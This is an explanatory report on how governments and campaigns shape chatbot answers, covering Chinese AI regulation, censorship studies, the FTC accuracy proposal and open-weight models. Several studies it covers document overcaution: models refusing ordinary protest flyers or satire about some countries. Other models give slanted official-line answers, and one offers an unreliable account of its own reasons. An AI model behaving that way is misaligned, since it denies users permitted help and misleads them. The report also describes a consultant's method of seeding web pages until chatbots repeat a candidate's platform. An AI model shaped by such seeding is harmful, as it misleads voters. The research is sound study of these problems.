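American political campaigns are trying something similar on a smaller scale. In October 2026 a Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, described the consulting firm Visigent's pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages and citations on sites that chatbots often use. It would buy placements on well-regarded websites and produce material for YouTube and for Reddit, which the firm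 said carries unusual weight in chatbots' searches. It would then keep asking the chatbots political questions and changing the pages until the answers reflected Minogue's platform.

It is unclear from the story whether the campaign accepted the offer or whether the method works, and a firm selling a service has an incentive to sound confident. The potential audience is large, though. The head of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. Text-message chatbots are very inefficient because almost nobody replies to them. A campaign that gets its wording into a chatbot's answer avoids this problem because the voters have asked the question themselves.

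Supplying text for chatbots can also be harmless. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of Denver's regional transit district. The office was so obscure that chatbots told people it might not exist. He created a profile on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, and got profiles for his opponents too, so that the site would list the race. Voters ended up with more accurate information. The case also shows that one person can easily supply most of the information a chatbot has about a minor subject, and a less scrupulous candidate could have written only about himself.

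Unlike a campaign, a government can remove other people's text as well as add its own. Suppose 100 web pages give the official account of an event and 900 give other accounts. An outsider would have to write 800 more pages to bring the official account up to half of the total. A government that controls the websites could instead delete 800 of the others. It can do this only on sites within its reach, which is one reason to expect the effect on model answers to be strongest in a language whose speakers mostly live under that government.

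### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot

Text on the web affects every developer who collects it, but law can regulate the model directly. In Messing's tests of nine recent models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both English and Chinese, so the language of the question can't explain the result. Its English answers sometimes used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy".

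China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to any generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China, but exempt models that a company or university develops without offering them to the public. The US policy on political bias instead sets conditions for models that federal agencies buy.

Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". They may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The ban also covers terrorism, obscenity and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from generating it, correct the model through further training, and report the content to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people need a security assessment and must register their algorithms.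 Inspectors can require a company to explain where its training data came from and what rules its staff used to label it. A company that breaks the rules may get a warning or, in serious cases, an order to suspend the service. The internet regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it doesn't comply.

The Measures also require companies to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. They don't specify what a company should do when an accurate account harms the nation's image.

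The draft national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, May 2024) would require companies to check each data source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the material was "illegal and unhealthy", the company couldn't use the source at all. That category includes harm to the image of the state as well as pornography and incitement to violence. Read literally, the rule could exclude an entire foreign newspaper, including its science and sports pages, because one article in fifteen was about Chinese repression. Companies would also have to filter whatever they did collect and balance foreign data with domestic data.

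The draft also requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce banned content, and to answer all others normally. A company therefore couldn't comply just by refusing everything political, and would have to find acceptable answers to many sensitive questions.

The regulator enforces these rules. It reported that during a campaign from April to July 2025, the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their software for blocking political and pornographic content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the report and gives official figures showing that 238 services completed registration in 2024.

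### What Chinese models refuse and what they get wrong

Pan and Xu tested nine models, four from China and five from the United States, on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Their 145 questions concerned events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Each model answered every question in 100 separate conversations.

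When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even with refusals excluded.

The researchers then counted answers that missed the key facts entirely. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%, compared with 6–10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range. Some of these answers disputed the question, such as one with the claim that there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng is a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that referred to managing the internet "in accordance with the law". A few were made up, including a Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as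 a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

These failures could come from the training text rather than from the companies' efforts to comply with the law. If censors have deleted most Chinese pages about Liu Xiaobo, a model trained on what remains may be unable to identify him. Pan and Xu use two comparisons to argue that this can't explain the whole gap.

The first comparison is between languages. If censored Chinese text were the cause, a Chinese model should refuse far less in English, where text is much less censored. Refusals did fall in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The second comparison uses 30 less-sensitive questions on subjects people in China can openly look up. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap narrowed. Weak technology or a generally cautious design should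 have produced similar gaps on both sets of questions.

The comparison between languages is weaker than it looks, because in the Llama experiment Chinese state text also affected answers in other languages. The comparison between topics is weaker too, because the sensitive subjects are the ones missing from Chinese websites, and those gaps in the training text could also make models do worse on questions about them.

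But text missing from the training data should produce ignorance or errors, and it doesn't obviously explain polite refusals. The American models may have learned from much of the same Chinese web text, yet they hardly ever refused. Refusals usually come from post-training or a filter, and the company controls both, so they are good evidence that the companies restricted their models on purpose. The errors are more ambiguous, and the invented biography of Liu Xiaobo looks more like a gap in the model's knowledge than an official line.

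Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, had by far the lowest refusal rate of the four, which is consistent with the Measures having increased refusals. But it is a single model, and it came out of a university, so its makers may have had different priorities.

Most of the nine models date from 2023, and Ozerov found in 2026 that newer Chinese models vary widely. Censorship can also appear where users don't expect it. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

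### Refusals that follow the censors' priorities

A model that refuses political questions may just be cautious, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked for a more specific pattern, drawing on research into Chinese social media. That research found that censors often leave harsh criticism of the government online but delete posts that could lead to collective action. They delete even posts that support the government, because the authorities worry about crowds whatever their message.

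One study tested ten models from China, the United States and independent open-weight developers. In one experiment, researchers set the same political request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. In another, they varied whether the request would help people organize and whether it supported or opposed the government. Whether it would help people organize affected refusals more than which side it took. Chinese models often refused to help with peaceful rallies in support of the government.

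General caution can't easily explain a refusal that appears when the only change is from another country's name to "China". The overall difference between Chinese and American models was less reliable, because it depended on which models the researchers included. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know whether the pattern comes from the law, the training text or the developers' own choices.

The models are also less precise than the human censors. They refused some criticism that had no potential to organize anyone, although in separate tests they could tell criticism from organizing. A company that faces penalties only when its model says too much has good reason to err toward refusing. A government that uses public complaints to learn about corrupt local officials might not want this, but a company can't easily build that tolerance into a model.

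### From refusing to reframing

A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can ask elsewhere, but may not notice when a fluent answer follows the official line. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals and answers of this kind separately in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine open-weight models that can interpret pictures, seven from China and two from elsewhere, in 21,708 trials. Most trials asked a model to describe a photograph on a sensitive subject, such as the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. Others gave only a name and asked the model to introduce the person or event.

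Two AI judges decided whether each response advanced the Chinese government's account, for example by describing the Tank Man photograph as a military parade or calling detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Three human experts checked a sample of 200 responses, and their majority view agreed with the judges 89% of the time.

Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, outright refusals became rarer and answers that followed the official line became more common. Counting only refusals would have suggested that censorship was easing. The evidence comes from one company's small models, which also grew from 7 to 9 billion parameters and changed design, so the company may not have planned the shift. Still, the shift is what one would expect under rules like those in the draft standard, which discourage needless refusals but continue to ban the content.

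Asking in Chinese rather than English also roughly tripled the odds of an answer that followed the official line. If 10% of the English answers did so, about 25% of the Chinese ones would. This happened in every model, including the two from outside China. In both languages, models from China followed the official line more than the others did, by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.2 depending on the judge.

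The two effects appeared to be independent, which makes sense if they have different causes. Every developer that collects Chinese web text takes in the same state media, but only Chinese companies answer to the Chinese regulator. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that both the prompt's language and the developer's home region were linked to how favorably 19 models described 3,991 political figures. Neither study can show that the region matters because of its laws, since companies in the same country also share a workforce, a market and a political culture.

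### Caution about other countries' laws

American companies' models sometimes behave as if Thailand's law against insulting the king applied when they serve a user in Australia, although the companies don't have to obey it there. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models from six companies. The Board, a group of outside experts, rules on Meta's content decisions. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and made one of the ten models, but the Board says Meta had no part in the research.

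The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each, it picked four targets, such as a named leader, an office or a ruling party. It made seven requests about each target: a critical protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, an argument justifying violence and a limerick about violence. Each request went to ten models five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 got a response. The researchers sent them all in English from Australia in March 2026, with the hosting companies' extra safety filters turned off.

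For the flyers and the non-violent limericks, the models refused an average of 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones, but individual models differed greatly.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
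| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals cited a rule against criticizing any political leader, which the flyers against Trump and Charles would have broken. A response from Gemini 3 Pro stated that it couldn't violate Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. As the Board points out, a model's explanation of its own behavior is not reliable evidence of the cause. A user who believes such an explanation may misunderstand the company's policy.

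Most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. This suggests more caution about helping people act together than about criticism itself. The refusals that Liu and colleagues studied suggest the same, but here the pattern appeared in American models too.

Whether a place was permissive or restrictive made no significant difference to how often models refused to give an opinion or to write about violence, but it did affect the opinions they gave. Models were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, and more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The reasoning that accompanied the answers partly explains the second result. When models advised against protesting, 57% of the responses about restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. This advice seems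 to reflect the danger to protesters more than approval of the government. The exception was DeepSeek, whose two models always said that there were no good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities.

The Board says it can't determine what caused any of these differences, and suggests training text, post-training, company policy and government pressure as possibilities. Its results are evidence against the simplest explanation, that companies told their models to respect foreign laws. Google faces the same foreign governments with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, yet one model refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer requested against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of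 the ten places, above that of one restrictive place. The two Claude models refused requests about Taiwan most often.

Much of the pattern more likely arises because models learned from their training text that certain subjects are dangerous or delicate. News stories about the Thai king often mention prison sentences for insulting him, and stories about Taiwan often mention the risk of war. Post-training that rewards caution on sensitive subjects could then turn these associations into refusals, even if no one at the company considered Thai law. This would also explain why the effect varies so much between models with different post-training. The explanation remains a guess, because the Board could examine only the models' outputs.

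After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusing a flyer or limerick were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1. The difference is statistically significant, but ten places are too few to say how large it would be across the world.

Even an accidental restriction affects people outside the country concerned. A model may refuse to help a Thai exile in Brisbane make a flyer for a legal protest. When a government demands that a social media company remove a post, the company can hide it in that country and leave it visible everywhere else, but a tendency to refuse that is trained into a model's weights applies to users in every country. Meta, Google and X publish figures on the removal requests they receive from governments. The Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect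 their models in the same way, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. Until they do, outsiders have no good way to distinguish a company that complied with a government request from one whose model became cautious through training.

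## Whether a government can set the standard of accuracy

The Chinese government bans certain content from chatbots. The United States has tried an approach that sounds less controversial: requiring models to be accurate and free of hidden political aims. The Trump administration first applied this requirement to the language models that federal agencies buy. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a similar standard for companies that sell AI to the public.

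### Terms for the models that agencies buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. One of its complaints is that an image generator changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. The order allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles.

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to put historical accuracy, science and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out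 about them. A company can therefore comply in part through disclosure, for example by showing the agency its system prompt.

Vought's memo, M-26-04, put the order into practice in December 2025. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI", so its version of the neutrality principle no longer singles out one side. Agencies must ask every seller for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
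- a summary of the model's training, risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more can ask for the results of bias tests, a list of any training that took place outside the United States, and an account of any changes the seller made to comply with another government's rules, whether that government is an American state or a foreign country.

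These requirements go into the contract. A seller that won't correct a violation can lose the contract, and the executive order makes the seller pay for removing the model. The memo isn't binding for national security systems or for models that agencies get under a free open-source license, though it encourages agencies to check both. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

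The memo sets no passing score on any test of bias and gives no example of an answer that would break either principle. Agencies mostly have to rely on documents that sellers wrote about their own products. This makes the rules easy to meet, but leaves much to the judgment of the official who reads the documents.

### The Federal Trade Commission's argument

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Since 1984 the Commission has treated a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The proposed statement of July 1, 2026 applies this test to AI. Its reasoning, as ZwillGen and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* set it out, has five steps:

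1. AI companies lead consumers to believe that their systems aim for the best output that current technology and resources allow. They do this in their advertising and by selling the systems as tools for solving problems.
2. Consumers rely on this and seldom check the answers, so they reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers toward some other aim, without disclosing it, is likely to mislead them.
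4. The deception matters, because people may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised or rely on answers that are worse by design.
5. The company has therefore probably broken the law, whatever its motive, even if a state law required the steering.

The Commission exempts hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. It also lets companies take cybersecurity measures and block content that the US Constitution doesn't protect. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the Commission also accepts that systems balance accuracy against aims such as brevity, and that users may want inaccurate output, as in fiction.

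A company can also avoid liability by disclosing what it is doing, but a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

The FTC (2026) announced that its two commissioners had voted 2–0 to invite the public's views on the draft, which is titled *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Comments closed on July 31, and at the end of August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as proposed. Even a final version wouldn't have the force of law. It would explain how the Commission reads an existing statute, and the Commission would still have to persuade a court to accept that reading.

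### The conflict with Colorado

Colorado is the Commission's main example of a government pushing companies to steer their models. The state's original AI act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", such as a hiring program that unfairly rejects applicants of one race. In April 2026 xAI sued to overturn it, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Colorado replaced the act with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the Commission thinks the new version "poses many of the same concerns", as PPC Land reports. The Commission argues that companies might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for results that differ between groups, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires them to do so.

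The Commission's own disclosure rule weakens that argument. Steptoe points out that a company could follow Colorado's law and tell users, prominently and persistently, that it puts complying with the law ahead of what they expect. The company could then obey both governments. Courts can also override a state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal one, but no court has yet ruled whether Section 5 displaces a law like Colorado's.

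The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, makes another objection, arguing that a company doesn't deceive consumers by preventing its system from producing discriminatory results. The Commission concedes that consumers don't expect a system to produce content that the First Amendment, the Constitution's guarantee of free speech, clearly doesn't protect. Illegal discrimination in hiring or lending has no such protection, so by the Commission's own reasoning, consumers don't expect it.

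The Colorado dispute is mostly about decisions on jobs, loans and housing. It has little bearing on how a chatbot describes a war or an election, but the Commission's theory of deception would apply to those descriptions too.

### Why supporters think hidden aims deceive people

A person who asks a chatbot about a tax plan can't see what the company told the model to do. Many people are in this position. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) cites Pew surveys in which about half of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. It also cites a finding that people who see an AI summary in their search results click on its sources only 1% of the time. The Commission says people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. According to PPC Land, that figure comes from a Forbes column about research by Anthropic,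 so it is weak evidence about the public as a whole, but the argument would hold even if the figure were much lower.

Readers of a partisan newspaper usually know its politics and can allow for them, but users of a chatbot that its maker advertises as accurate have no reason to do the same. *AI Transparency*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that people noticed Google's altered historical images only because the mistakes were so clumsy. Most people know roughly what the Founding Fathers looked like, but an answer about immigration policy could be slanted the same way without containing any error that a user would recognize.

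The supporters' theory also doesn't require the government to decide what is true, at least in the clearest cases. In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. If a company advertised a "truth-seeking" chatbot and deliberately gave it that instruction, the Commission could compare the advertisement with the instruction without deciding whether Musk or Trump had spread misinformation. The Commission can also demand internal records, which would help it show that a company intended a slant, something outside auditors can seldom do.

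This is a good argument against a company that says one thing and orders another, but it doesn't cover slants that nobody ordered. City Journal, a conservative magazine that worries about uniformly slanted chatbots, accepts that bias often comes from training text or from the assumptions of well-meaning human trainers. A ban on deliberate steering wouldn't address such bias, and neither would most disclosure rules, since a company can't disclose a slant it hasn't noticed.

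### Whether accuracy is where a model starts

The order that led to the proposed statement refers to laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models", which suggests that models are truthful until someone alters them. The advocacy organizations Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reject this assumption in a joint comment (2026). They argue that pre-training teaches a model patterns in text rather than facts about the world, and that anyone doing post-training has to choose what a good answer looks like.

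The Commission's treatment of hallucinations shows the problem. Suppose a model that always answers gets 80 of 100 factual questions right and 20 wrong. Its developer could instead train it to decline when it is unsure, so that it gets 70 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 25. The second version gives fewer correct answers, but 93% of its answers are correct, compared with 80% for the first. Either version could count as more accurate. The first version's 20 errors also result partly from a deliberate choice by the developer, so the Commission can't cleanly separate technical limits from design.

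ZwillGen gives a similar example about models' tendency to agree with users. A developer that trains this out of a model could be making it more accurate or overriding what users want. The firm also disputes the idea that reducing bias makes models less accurate. Early facial recognition systems learned mostly from pictures of white men and worked badly on other people. Correcting the imbalance made the systems more accurate across the whole population.

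The phrase "suppression of accuracy" is therefore misleading if it means pushing a model away from a natural state of truthfulness. But a company can deceive people without doing that. No newspaper article is neutral, yet a newspaper that secretly took money to praise a product would still be deceiving its readers. The objection refutes the Commission's description of how models work but leaves its theory about broken promises mostly intact.

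### A question with no best answer

The Commission's theory is harder to apply to questions that have several good answers. ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King. ChatGPT's other choice was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. In the longer lists that followed, Claude included Rosa Parks and Gemini included Eleanor Roosevelt, but all ten of ChatGPT's names were men.

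Ford ranks high if influence means changing how people work and travel, Einstein if it means changing science, and King if it means changing law and politics. Suppose one developer told its model to include at least one woman in any list of influential people. The Commission might call this an undisclosed ideological objective. If another developer told its model to rank people by their effect on the economy, that would favor Ford and other businessmen, but few people would call it ideological. Neither list need contain a false statement, so a test of accuracy wouldn't help the Commission distinguish them. To punish only the first developer, it would have to judge which aim was ideological.

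Some questions have right answers. Chinese troops fired on the crowds in Beijing in 1989, for example, and a regulator could say so without taking sides in any reasonable dispute. But *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from CHAI, a research center at Berkeley, points out that a standard of accuracy would miss an AI that steers people's views using only true facts.

CHAI proposes that as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should consider an answer fair to their own view. A regulator could measure this with a survey and wouldn't have to decide who was right. However, if enough people hold false beliefs, the method gives them a say in how a model describes the facts. Somebody also has to decide which sides count. A survey about Tiananmen Square in June 1989 would give very different results if it treated the Chinese government's supporters as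 one of the two sides.

### The constitutional objection

The ACLU, the EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute, which disagree about much else, all argued that the proposal would let the government judge truth. Cato warned that the Commission could punish any company whose idea of objectivity differed from its own. It compared the proposal with a warning that the Commission sent Apple News in February 2026 about its selection of news.

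The objectors rely heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*. In that 2024 case, the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. It added that the government may not change the mix of private speech to correct what it sees as bias. The ACLU compares the rules that developers write for their models to a platform's rules about posts. EFF and its partners ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. In their example, an agency declares that newspapers promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a permanent disclaimer.

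A defender of the Commission could reply that it has always policed false claims about products. Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI has no exemption from Section 5 and cites recent cases, including one against DoNotPay, which claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and one over a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text. Claims like these are specific enough to test. A company that advertises 98% accuracy can run its detector on sample texts and count the errors. "Truth-seeking" is much vaguer, and the Commission would have to examine a chatbot's political answers to decide whether it lived up to the claim.

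The distinction between commercial and political speech matters here because courts protect advertisements less than other speech. TechFreedom (2026) complains that the Commission never explains how its power over deceptive advertising could extend to the practices the Commission describes. Most of the objectors would accept the Commission's role if it limited itself to testable claims.

The Commission quotes xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Both slogans encourage people to expect accurate answers, and neither would alert anyone to a secret political instruction. The joint comment from EFF and its partners is therefore less convincing when it argues that these are different promises, so consumers must already know that chatbots have different aims.

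Their argument about favoritism is stronger. The Commission's examples include a developer that corrects supposed "historical injustices" in the facts and one that puts "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. Both are things the administration's opponents might do. The same legal theory would let a later Commission decide that a chatbot had suppressed accuracy about climate change or vaccines and demand a disclaimer or a new design.

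### Truthfulness standards and who controls them

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. Institutions would test systems before release and judge complaints afterward, and the standard would rise as the technology improved.

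A standard against negligent falsehoods is almost the reverse of the Commission's approach, which excuses hallucinations and looks for hidden aims. It would count an avoidable hallucination as a violation, whatever the developer intended. It would be easier to apply to Grok's output questioning the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, because an evaluator would only have to check the claim. But it would do little about a one-sided answer made entirely of true sentences, whereas the Commission could act if it found an instruction to write such answers.

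Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. The wording of a standard offers little protection against this, since China's rules also call for truthful and accurate training data.

A government can capture the standard of accuracy even if every verdict is correct. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims about politics, 50 favoring the governing party and 50 favoring the opposition. An agency investigates 45 of the claims that favor the opposition and 5 of those that favor the governing party. It correctly finds all 50 to be false, and the developer fixes them. The model now makes half as many errors, but 45 of the remaining 50 favor the governing party.

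An appeals court that reviewed each decision separately would find nothing wrong. A better safeguard would be to take the choice of questions away from the government of the day, for example by drawing them at random from a list agreed on in advance by people from several parties. Having several competing evaluators would also help, provided the government didn't choose which of them counted.

### Dictating answers, requiring disclosure and choosing what to buy

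A government that dictates content has to decide which answers are acceptable, and its mistakes affect everyone. Under a disclosure rule, it only has to check whether a company has described its product honestly. When a government sets terms for its own purchases, other customers remain free to choose differently.

The Commission's proposal comes close to dictating content, although it is formally a disclosure rule that lets a company pursue any aim it announces. The company would have to tell users repeatedly that it puts some objective ahead of what they expect, and the Commission would judge afterward whether the notice was prominent enough. Most companies would probably rather change the model than display such a notice. EFF and its partners also object that the rule would force companies to profess a belief about themselves, which courts rarely allow.

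They would accept some rules that require companies to publish facts, such as where the training data came from or what the system prompt contains. A system prompt already exists, so publishing it doesn't require anyone to take a position. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some openness about system prompts. They think any requirement to publish test results should wait until researchers agree on better tests.

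Published prompts can't reveal a slant that came from training, and most users would never read them, though journalists could read them and tell others. The Commission has some reason to want more than a general label, because in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment a notice that the chatbot was meant to persuade protected people much better than an "AI-generated" label.

FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media that an adversarial government controls. This is practical when a chatbot has searched the web, because the company knows which pages it used. It is much harder when the influence comes from pre-training, because nobody can reliably trace a sentence to particular documents. Deciding which governments count as adversarial would also be a political choice. FDD's list of countries that try to shape chatbots' answers includes Turkey, a member of NATO,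 as well as China, Iran and Russia.

Purchasing rules raise fewer constitutional problems, and even EFF and its partners think the 2025 order may well be lawful as applied to the government's own models. Those rules can still affect the public. A company that retrains a model to win federal contracts might sell the same version to everyone, because maintaining two is expensive. It has less reason to do so if a different system prompt is enough, as the separate business version of Grok showed. Agencies also put chatbots on their own websites, where the government chooses the account of events that citizens receive. The memo notes that agencies may need more documentation for public-facing models but leaves that decision to them.

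## Who gains and who loses control when weights are public

Purchasing terms, consumer law and China's content rules work through the companies that sell or host models. They are much less effective on copies that people have already downloaded. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which came from China, were only a few months behind the best closed models.

### Where open-weight models stood in late 2026

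*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

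The gap widens by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, which Raschka's measure can't include.

Closed models' three-month lead over open ones gives little protection against propagandists. The contest in which models out-argued champion debaters ended in May 2026, and by December anyone could download a model that scored as well on general ability as a closed one from the start of September. Persuasiveness also depends on post-training, but the large British study found that even a model small enough for a laptop could rival an older version of GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies.

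The number of people who use these models is harder to establish. Wang writes that Chinese models accounted for over half of global token use in February 2026 (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). That figure probably describes a single platform, because Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Chinese models overtook American ones that month on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account.

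Chinese models have a large share of OpenRouter's traffic. In the week to November 22, six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. These figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), which warns against reading them as shares of the world market. They leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps such as ChatGPT, and copies that people run on their own machines.

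Tokens are also a poor guide to what people ask about. In November, accounts that behaved like agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps) used 79% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at each step. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person. Agents made only 21% of the requests.

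Open-weight models accounted for 78% of the tokens in the last full week of November, while closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending. Seven Chinese companies account for 83% of the open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data.

These numbers show that software developers rely heavily on Chinese open-weight models, but not that many people learn about the world from them. An agent could pass on a model's account of events when it researches a subject and writes a report, but it has no reason to when it repairs a spreadsheet.

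### What DeepSeek-R1 passed on

DeepSeek-R1 is a useful test of how much censorship survives when a developer publishes a model's weights. The official app's filters stay on DeepSeek's servers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examines what censorship is in the weights.

The researchers wanted questions that R1 in particular would not answer properly. An existing set of 1,156 questions on Chinese politics was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them too. Many asked for something harmful that happened to involve China. So they gathered new questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and dropped any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they kept those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 questions in English.

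Only 2.7% of the censored answers were refusals. In the rest, R1 gave a stock statement favorable to China. When the researchers asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step in both kinds of censored answer.

The researchers had picked these questions for being censored, so the collection can't be used to measure how often R1 censors. To find that rate, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. Its lowest rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that led to a famine around 1960.

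The researchers also put the 10,030 questions to several of R1's relatives.

| Model | Questions censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% (the researchers selected them for this) |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general model that DeepSeek used in making R1 | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | 0.15–0.30% |
| R1 1776, a version retrained by the company Perplexity | 0% |

The questions were chosen because R1 failed on them, which exaggerates the difference between R1 and V3, since almost any other model would do better. But R1 also censored nearly everything in the fresh set of questions, so most of its censorship probably came from its own post-training and not from anything it shared with V3.

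Translation weakened the censorship. R1 censored 99.6% of the questions in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek focused more on some languages than others when it trained R1 to censor.

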